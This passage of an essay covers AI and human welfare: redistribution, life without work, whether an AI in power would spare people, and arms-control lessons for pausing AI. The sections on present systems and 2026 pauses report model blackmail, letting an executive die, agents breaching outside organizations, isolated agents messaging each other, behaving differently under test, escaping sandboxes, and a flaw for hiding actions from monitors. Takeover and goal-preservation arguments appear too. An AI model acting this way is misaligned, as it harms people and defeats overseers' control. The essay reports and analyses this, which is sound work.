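However, people might not be provided for even if doing so were cheap. A group of economists including Paul Niehaus estimated in 2025 that cash payments could roughly end extreme poverty for 0.3 percent of world output, yet about 800 million people remain extremely poor. Rich countries gave 0.33 percent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, and they spent it on many things besides helping the poorest people. Aid is a useful test because its recipients can't vote in the donor countries and pay no taxes there. Most of humanity would be in the same position if AI companies and their owners were in a few countries. Giving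 the same share of income as today would be enough to provide for them if the economy were 300 times as large, but not if it were ten times as large.

Democracies support children, who may pay taxes later, and pensioners, who vote, but they also pay for the care of people with severe disabilities from birth, many of whom will never do either. Their families' influence explains some of this support, and concern for the people themselves surely explains some too. But such concern didn't protect disabled patients in Nazi Germany, where propaganda called them "useless eaters" and the regime gassed about 70,000 of them in 1940 and 1941. Public protest, including a bishop's sermons, helped stop the gassings, although doctors went on killing patients by other means. The protesters had influence partly because the regime needed their support for the war.

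The riskiest period may therefore come early. If wages collapsed when output had only doubled, giving everyone today's average income would take half of everything produced, and the people paying would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Taxes and shared ownership

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows that when AI raises total output, transfers can leave all workers better off. But in its model, workers whose wages AI has raised fund these transfers. If human labor had lost its value, there would be no such workers, and somebody would have to tax or share the machines instead.

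*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways to do this. In its model, production needs physical machines and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all of it, companies can copy the software onto any free chip. Chips and robots are then scarcer than software, so nearly all income goes to their owners. In the United States, ownership is already much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, income before redistribution is 0.42, wealth is 0.75 and publicly traded shares are above 0.9.

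| Remedy | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Basic income from a tax on capital, including chips and robots | Governments continuing to collect the tax and to raise the payments |
| Basic capital, meaning shares in the economy for everyone | Secure property rights, and rules against selling the shares |
| Auctioned permits to build robots and compute, with the revenue shared out | Inspectors who can find the factories and data centers |
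| Tax on AI use, or token tax | AI services remaining expensive |
| Consumption tax | People, not machines, using most of what the economy produces |
| Land tax | Land earning a much larger share of income than now |

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. How much it pays matters as much as whether it exists. If a government fixed it at today's average income and the economy then doubled every year, after ten years it would be worth about a thousandth of the new average. Growiec and colleagues would therefore link the payment to income from capital, but they expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

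Basic capital gives people the source of the income as well, and its value grows with the economy. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar proposal to use taxes on capital to distribute ownership directly to citizens. Russia shows why people must not be able to sell their shares. In 1992 its government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry.

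A public fund prevents this but leaves politicians in charge. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,050 to $1,020 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court allowed the cut. Every remedy in the table relies on a government that people can still influence. Shared ownership has the advantage that ending it requires taking people's property, whereas a government can end a payment by leaving it out of a budget.

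Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how heavily governments should tax AI systems that accumulate their own resources. They compare such a tax to harvesting something that regrows, such as fish. Taking too much now leaves less to grow for later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future. The comparison assumes that people still have the power to collect the tax.

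Owners can also move to avoid taxes. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that corporate profits are hard to tax because companies shift them to low-tax countries by moving their patents there. A country can tax its own land or the AI services sold within its borders, but a poor country would collect little from either. Supporting its people would require an international agreement or voluntary foreign aid, and none of the proposals explains how to make rich countries keep paying.

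### Life without necessary work

Even people with secure incomes might not have a worthwhile place in society. Kaczynski compared people provided for in this way to domestic animals. He dismissed hobbies, sport and even most scientific research as "surrogate activities", which people take up only because their real needs are too easily met. By this standard, most people in rich countries already depend on surrogate activities, yet many are satisfied with their lives.

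In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards would be four to eight times as high within a century and that people might work 15 hours a week. He expected people to cope with the extra leisure, but he dreaded the adjustment because they had evolved to strive and because he thought most of the idle rich of his time had set a depressing example. He was about right on living standards, but full-time employees still work around 40 hours a week. Most people have used their greater productivity to buy more rather than to stop working, so it remains an open question how well they would cope with that much leisure.

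The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still exercise, study, decorate their homes and raise children. In deep redundancy, those activities lose their practical purpose too. A pill could keep people fit, a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains, and a robot could bring up their children better than they could.

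Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities that they value for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. Getting a golf ball into a hole, for example, matters only because the players have agreed on rules that make it hard. Other purposes would not be artificial, because they depend on other people caring who does something. If a woman's friend wants her at his wedding, or she has promised her father to look after his grave herself, no machine can do it for her. But such purposes would hardly satisfy someone who wants to cure a disease and for whom it matters that patients would die without her work.

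### Evidence from people without jobs

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues spent months studying unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone had depended on a textile factory that had closed. People had far more free time but did less with it. Borrowing from the library fell by almost half, although the library had stopped charging a fee. The villagers were also desperately poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

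A recent experiment separated the effects of work and money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One did simple paid work for about two months, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third got only a small fee for answering surveys. Work improved mental well-being considerably more than money alone did, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees had very little else to do in the camps, so the benefit of a job may have been unusually large.

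Working only a few hours a week may be enough to protect people's mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed about 71,000 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When unemployed people started working eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 percent on average, and longer hours brought no further improvement. The people who found jobs may already have been recovering, so the work may not have caused the whole drop.

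Part of the harm of unemployment comes from how others see it. Using German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with life when they retired, although their days hardly changed. They no longer felt they ought to be working. Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt men in Britain less where more of the people around them were unemployed. If nobody were expected to work, much of the shame would probably disappear. Marienthal shows that removing the shame would not be enough if people were also poor and had no hope of anything better.

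Retirement is closer to the future that optimists have in mind, and the evidence on how it affects people is mixed. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from the effects of the poor health that often causes it. They found that retirement made people healthier and more satisfied. But Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 percent just after they turn 62, when they can first claim a public pension and many stop working.

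Trials of unconditional cash show what people do when they need a wage less. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement faded. In a German trial, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about as much as the 1,580 people in the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives.

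All these people lived in societies that still depended on human work. Those in the cash trials knew that the payments would end, so they had a reason to keep their jobs. Retired people can look back on a career, and many help to raise grandchildren. The studies give some evidence that people can live well without a job if they have enough money, company and something to do. They can't show what life would be like for people who grew up knowing that no one would ever need their work.

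Surveys of satisfaction also can't be used to refute Kaczynski, because he expected people in such a world to be happy as a result of others shaping them to be. To find out whether people had a place in the sense of control, a researcher would have to ask what happened when they wanted something that the machines' owners did not.

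## Whether machines in control would spare humans

AI systems might also obey no owner and hold all real power, whether they seized it or people gradually handed it over. People would then survive only if the machines had a reason to keep them. According to a well-known argument, most machines would instead have a reason to remove them.

### Why machines might remove people without hating them

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do great harm. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more by improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring resources. He expected advanced systems of any design to do these things "unless explicitly counteracted".

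Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. For example, a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate more digits of pi. It would cooperate with people or destroy them, depending on which produced more digits.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gave reasons a completely indifferent AI might kill people. It could burn living things as fuel. It could capture all the sun's light for its own use, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that people were more likely to die as a by-product of rapid industrial growth that wrecked the climate.

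In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes a catastrophe likely. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe, he argues, has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

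Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version of their model, an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a random reward. Being switched off is the best outcome only one time in ten, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 91 states and the rest of the world nine, then by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. Even if most possible goals would favor avoiding shutdown, an agent trained for a particular purpose may not have one of those goals.

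These are good objections to the claim that AI systems would seize power, but they are weaker once the systems have it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence often has limited predictive use but is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A weak system that tries to take farmland from people risks being shut down, while one that already rules risks almost nothing. To hold back, it would need some value that counts against taking the land, like the one that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks.

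### Upkeep and trade

Machines that still needed people to repair power lines and run chip plants would have to keep some of them alive. This reason to spare people would end once machines could maintain and reproduce their entire industrial base without human labor.

After that, people might still have something to sell. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks even ants could do useful work for people, who don't hire them because ants can't understand an offer or keep a promise. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), she responds to the common objection that AI systems wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3, and that for about $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. A human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. AI systems could explain to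 people what they wanted, and even someone with no skills could accept payment to move out of the way, which might cost less than removing her by force.

But ants can get into pipes and crevices people can't reach, whereas machines may eventually do everything people do. Grace concedes that people could then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She doubts that this would happen as soon as AI became powerful, so people might still be useful in some niches for a while.

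Machines that traded with humans would also have to check people's work and wait for their answers, which could outweigh the gains. If a machine can do a job for ten cents and a person would do it for five, spending six cents to check the person's work wipes out the saving. A one-minute wait would be like 17 hours to a system that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person. Better communication would reduce the checking and waiting, but the gain from each trade would also shrink as machines improved.

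Even when trade is profitable, theft may be more profitable. The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other side's land, as Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than anything its inhabitants could make on it. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode with Andrey Fradkin, the economist Seth Benzell raises a related problem, that a very powerful AI might use up the materials people need to work at all.

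For these reasons, humans' place is unstable if it rests only on their usefulness. Suppose a woman's work is worth $20 a day to the machines, and the land and energy that keep her alive could earn them at most $5 a day if used for something else. She is safe until better machines reduce the value of her work to $4, or find a way to earn $25 from the same land and energy. She then loses that safety even though she works as well as before and the machines' attitude to her hasn't changed. Technical progress tends to lower the first figure and raise the second. By the same reasoning, Soares expects an indifferent AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

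### Law and property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe even if they weren't useful. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills and mostly needs her neighbors to obey the law and respect her property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, robbing people would undermine a system every robot relied on. People could then live on their investments.

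Hanson's plan would work only if the robots couldn't safely make an exception for humans. A commenter on Soares's essay doubted this, noting that colonial powers constantly fought one another while they conquered everyone else. Law didn't prevent such exceptions. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, and settlers remained just as confident in their own titles. Machines could easily tell humans from other machines, so an exception for humans need not make them worry about their own property. People again have only instrumental value in this plan, since the machines respect their property as a means of keeping order and would stop protecting them once they could keep order without including them.

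The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an earlier stage, when either side could still win a conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and AI systems with different goals would each have a reason to strike first. People could switch off or retrain a system that had no rights, so it would have little to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The systems could then pursue their goals through trade, and a war would put their gains at risk.

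Trade would protect people only if the AI systems expected to gain more from it than from attacking. Suppose future trade with people is worth 30 units to the systems, seizing everything people own would be worth 50, and losing a war would be worth −100. If they have a 60 percent chance of winning, attacking is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so they do better by trading. If the chance rises to 99 percent, attacking is worth 48.5, more than the 30 from trade, so trade no longer protects people.

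The proposal could therefore keep the peace while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and it might give people time to build AI that values them. It can't do much for people whom the machines could defeat at will. It might also help machines gain that much power, because systems that can own property can accumulate it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farms, the robots enter the workforce as legal persons and promise to donate their earnings to charity. They still become the main producers and consumers, and hungry people who protest violently are killed as pests.

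### A little kindness

Sparing people would be so cheap that even a slight concern for them might be enough. The share of the sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disk divided by the area of a sphere around the sun at the Earth's distance:

*f* = π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the sun is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light, or less than one part in two billion. Machines that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost none of the sun's energy.

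The machines might lose about as much from the delay. If they held back their industry for a year to keep the Earth habitable, they would start to spread through space a year later. A civilization that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach everything within about 16 billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year, so by waiting a year the machines would lose roughly one part in five billion of everything they could have reached.

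Christiano estimates that sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on wild animals, and on gods most of them don't believe in. He thinks minds form their preferences in messy ways, so nobody can be confident that an AI would give no weight at all to the civilization that made it, and almost any weight would be enough when sparing humans takes so little. He could accept an estimate as low as 50 percent for the chance that it would care a little, but not 10 percent.

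Ryan Greenblatt made this case in more detail in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might be kind, or they might expect aliens they met later to reward them for having spared humanity. He lists several ways a slight motive could still fail. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. It might never get around to such a minor task, just as large organizations neglect small, easy ones. Or several AI systems might be racing one another, and any that slowed down for people would lose.

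War is the most serious of these exceptions. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could decide who wins. The takeover itself could also kill billions. Greenblatt guesses that, overall, a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

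Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't spare humans just because it would give up little by doing so. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion. The Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of his fortune would be $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he wanted to send it, he would, but his wealth would explain very little of that decision. Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system matters just as little to whether an AI would spare humans. Eight billion people use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even if it never left the planet.

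Both sides agree that a completely indifferent AI with total power would kill everyone, so they disagree mainly about how likely indifference is. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the chance that they would acquire such a preference in training at only 1 percent. No one has the data to calculate these figures or Greenblatt's 85 percent.

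Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI would have to care about humans in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they compare an AI that wanted to preserve humanity with people who want to preserve nature. Many conservationists would gladly rid nature of parasites that eat animals alive. An AI might likewise keep people but edit them to suit its taste. It might hold them forever to the moral standards of the 2020s, or grant every wish until someone wished for the end of the world. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.

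This is a strong argument that slight concern wouldn't give people a good future, but it is less convincing about survival, because several of these mistaken kinds of concern would still leave people alive. An AI with slight concern would value people for their own sake, but only a little, and they would have no control. It might stop sparing them in a war in which it needed every resource, or if it found something that satisfied the same preference better, such as simulated people who never complained.

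### Concern that training created

Developers hope to build AI systems that care about people as much as a good person would. Such systems would value people for their own sake, and enough to give up much more than a patch of sunlight to spare them.

Omohundro argues that a system that wants to achieve its goals also has a reason to keep them, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the original ones. An AI that valued people would therefore resist changes that made it stop valuing them, although Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to alter their own goals. But an AI whose values were slightly wrong would have the same reason to resist correction, so developers would have to find the mistakes before it became powerful enough to stop them from fixing it.

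Competition among machines could also end this kind of protection. If some systems cared about people and others didn't, those that cared would have to be strong enough to restrain the rest. Even a machine that cared deeply about someone's welfare could overrule her whenever it thought she was wrong, as the kind-hearted rulers in Kaczynski's passage would.

### What present systems do

Today's models usually express concern for people and act on it in ordinary use. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the model refused, explaining that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic of hundreds of thousands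 of conversations with its model Claude, found that Claude mostly expressed values such as helpfulness and transparency. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in about 3 percent of the conversations, typically when the user wanted something unethical.

Under pressure, models that talk about human welfare don't always put it first. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), another group at Anthropic had 16 leading models handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of runs. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, so the results don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use.

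A model's apparent values can also change easily. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

The clearest case of real systems exceeding their authority came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic later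 paused some of their work. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Omohundro's prediction well. The agents apparently had nothing against the company, but it had something useful for their task. The attack is much weaker evidence that they would kill anyone, because many people who would break into a computer would never commit murder. Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting it at any cost also applies here.

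No test of present systems can show what they would do if nobody could stop them, since none of them has been in that position. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people who seem to have no ambition, noting that nobody has ever offered them the universe. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of runs where it stated that it was being tested.

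Rare failures would be hard to find even with perfectly realistic tests. If a system passed a million independent tests without a catastrophic act, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system that made a billion important decisions would make about 3,000 catastrophic ones. The systems that might one day hold power will be successors of today's models, perhaps trained by other methods and partly by other AI systems. Developers can learn from present failures which methods produce unreliable concern for people, but they can't assume that a successor will inherit an earlier model's concern.

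## Whether dangerous technologies can be given up

Developers who can't be sure that powerful machines would keep caring about people could decide not to build them. Joy proposed this and thought the history of arms control gave good reason for hope. How far that history supports him depends on what people gave up in each case, how much they lost by doing so, who could have cheated, and how others would have noticed.

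### Nuclear weapons

In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Its members doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a country's peaceful plants from military ones. Under their plan no country would have such plants of its own, so finding one would prove cheating. Joy regarded this as a form of relinquishment.

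Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June and added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its few bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that the punishments doomed the Baruch Plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway.

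Nuclear weapons were too valuable for any country to give up at first, even though mines, large plants and test explosions would have made cheating on an agreement fairly easy to see. Later efforts did better because they asked for less. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Most other countries accept inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they gave up less than the United States would have. South Africa went further by dismantling its six bombs around 1990 and letting inspectors examine its records.

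### Biological and chemical weapons

Joy's main example of success is the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. Joy says the United States did this because these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states. The decision also sacrificed little military power, because the United States had nuclear weapons and its generals had little use for germs that act slowly and drift with the wind.

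The 1972 convention extended the ban to other countries but provided no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

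The American decision to give up biological weapons still made sense, because the United States could deter an attack without them. But it is a poor precedent for a technology that would give a cheater a decisive advantage.

The 1993 convention on chemical weapons has inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, so inspections haven't stopped all cheating.

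### Restraint among biologists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

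The US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976 and later relaxed them when no harm appeared. Diabetics could buy insulin from engineered bacteria by the early 1980s, so the pause delayed medicine very little. Few laboratories had the skill to cheat, and a scientist who did would have wanted to publish the result. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop together for a few months when they expect to start again, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up a field for good.

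Heritable gene editing has faced opposition for longer. He Jiankui defied a broad scientific consensus against it when he used edited embryos to start pregnancies, but others found out quickly, partly because he wanted the credit. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited the practice and found none that expressly allowed it. Few couples lose anything under these bans, because most people who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having doctors test their embryos.

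Restraint has weakened as investors have begun to see a market. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos to prevent disease, with Sam Altman among its backers. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. The same year, three organizations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

The request not to build mirror bacteria has so far been the easiest to follow, because nobody has any and there is no product to sell. However, a laboratory building a mirror cell might look much like one making ordinary artificial cells, so funders, suppliers and colleagues would probably have to notice the difference.

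### When cheating pays

Restraint has worked best when it meant giving up little money or military power, and when few people could do the forbidden work and most of them disliked the idea of doing it. It also helped if cheating required large facilities or produced something others would see.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a ban affects the inspections it needs. Suppose a state would gain *G* if it cheated without being caught and lose *L* if others caught it, which they would do with probability *p*. Cheating doesn't pay if

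*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

To deter cheating, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it if the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, and a chance above 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss. The Soviet Union may have gained little from its biological weapons, but it also had little to lose, because nobody could easily inspect or punish it.

A state that expects a forbidden technology to kill its own people has nothing to gain from cheating, so no inspectors are needed to watch it. Whether a ban works therefore depends largely on whether governments believe the warnings. If Chinese and American leaders both thought superintelligence would destroy them, they would more easily agree not to build it than if each thought it would win them the next war.

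### How AI compares

| Technology | Cost of giving it up | Who could cheat | How others might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in 1946 | The most powerful weapon in the world | A few states | Mines, plants and test explosions |
| Biological weapons in 1972 | A weapon of doubtful military use | Many states | Leaks and defectors |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Some months of research | A small number of laboratories | Published results |
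| Heritable gene editing | A treatment that few couples need | Many skilled laboratories and clinics | Births and publicity |
| Mirror bacteria | No existing product | Very few research groups | Funding, orders and colleagues |
| Training leading AI models | Great wealth and perhaps military dominance | A few companies and states | Chips, data centers and power use |
| Running copied AI models | A cheap and useful tool | Anyone with suitable computers | Mostly the harm they do |

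Training the most capable AI resembles making nuclear weapons in 1946, because cheating would be visible but restraint would mean giving up a great deal. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ operations and the chips work at 40 percent of an H100's top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Finishing in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips and well over 200 megawatts of power, including servers and cooling. A secret group with 1,000 chips would need about 79 years. Joy did not foresee that training would require an operation this large, which inspectors could look for.

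But this advantage could disappear. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months because of better methods. If that continued for five years, the group with 1,000 chips could finish in about five months. A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, and inspectors would again be trying to control knowledge. A draft treaty that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2025 includes limits on research for this reason.

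A trained model is also a file that people can copy. A ban on new training could prevent more capable models from being built, but it wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Inspectors can find a data center that serves millions of customers, but they could easily miss a few machines running a stolen or published model.

### McGinnis's objections

The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that giving up AI was infeasible. AI is central to modern military power, so countries that gave it up would hand an advantage to the worst governments on Earth. He expected verification to fail and thought governments could pressure or tempt scientists into breaking a ban. He wanted governments to support research on friendly AI instead, so that it would arrive before more dangerous kinds. He also thought AI would help people analyze the risks of biotechnology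 and nanotechnology.

McGinnis's military argument is stronger now than when he made it, but his doubts about verification came before AI training depended on huge numbers of specialized chips. Researchers have since worked out how inspectors might use that dependence. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer for a training record that explains the snapshots. They could check the record by repeating parts of the training.

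Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. The 290,000 in the example are about 2 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026, so a random check of 150 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, and nobody has a complete list.

Making that list may become harder. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the United States moved in November to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it wanted to make its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track two chip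 industries, including a Chinese one that does not depend on American suppliers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some use security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them, while others depend on people, including whistleblowers. Three independent checks that each had a 60 percent chance of catching a breach would together have about a 94 percent chance. But Baker and colleagues warned that many of the devices did not exist yet or needed much more testing.

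Whistleblowers partly answer McGinnis's point about scientists. A government can intimidate its researchers, but it can't be sure that none of them will talk, as Pasechnik did. But he left more than a decade after the Soviet violations began, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 after its agents had escaped from restricted environments. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until August 28. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that this pause lasted 11 days.

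OpenAI used the September pause to have AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two reviewers that it had repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

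Anthropic delayed its next leading model even though it had not had a new incident. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained model for research on making the next one more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei called such measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

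All of these were pauses, and both companies intended to go on to more capable models. The pauses were useful for repairs but brief, since 11 days is only 3 percent of a year. They also lacked two features of the pause before Asilomar, when researchers across the field stopped together and agreed on public rules before they resumed. OpenAI itself complained that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

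### Requests and promises from the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing such research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed. Unlike the biologists who warned about mirror life and decided not to build it, the signatories worked for companies that were still building the technology they feared.

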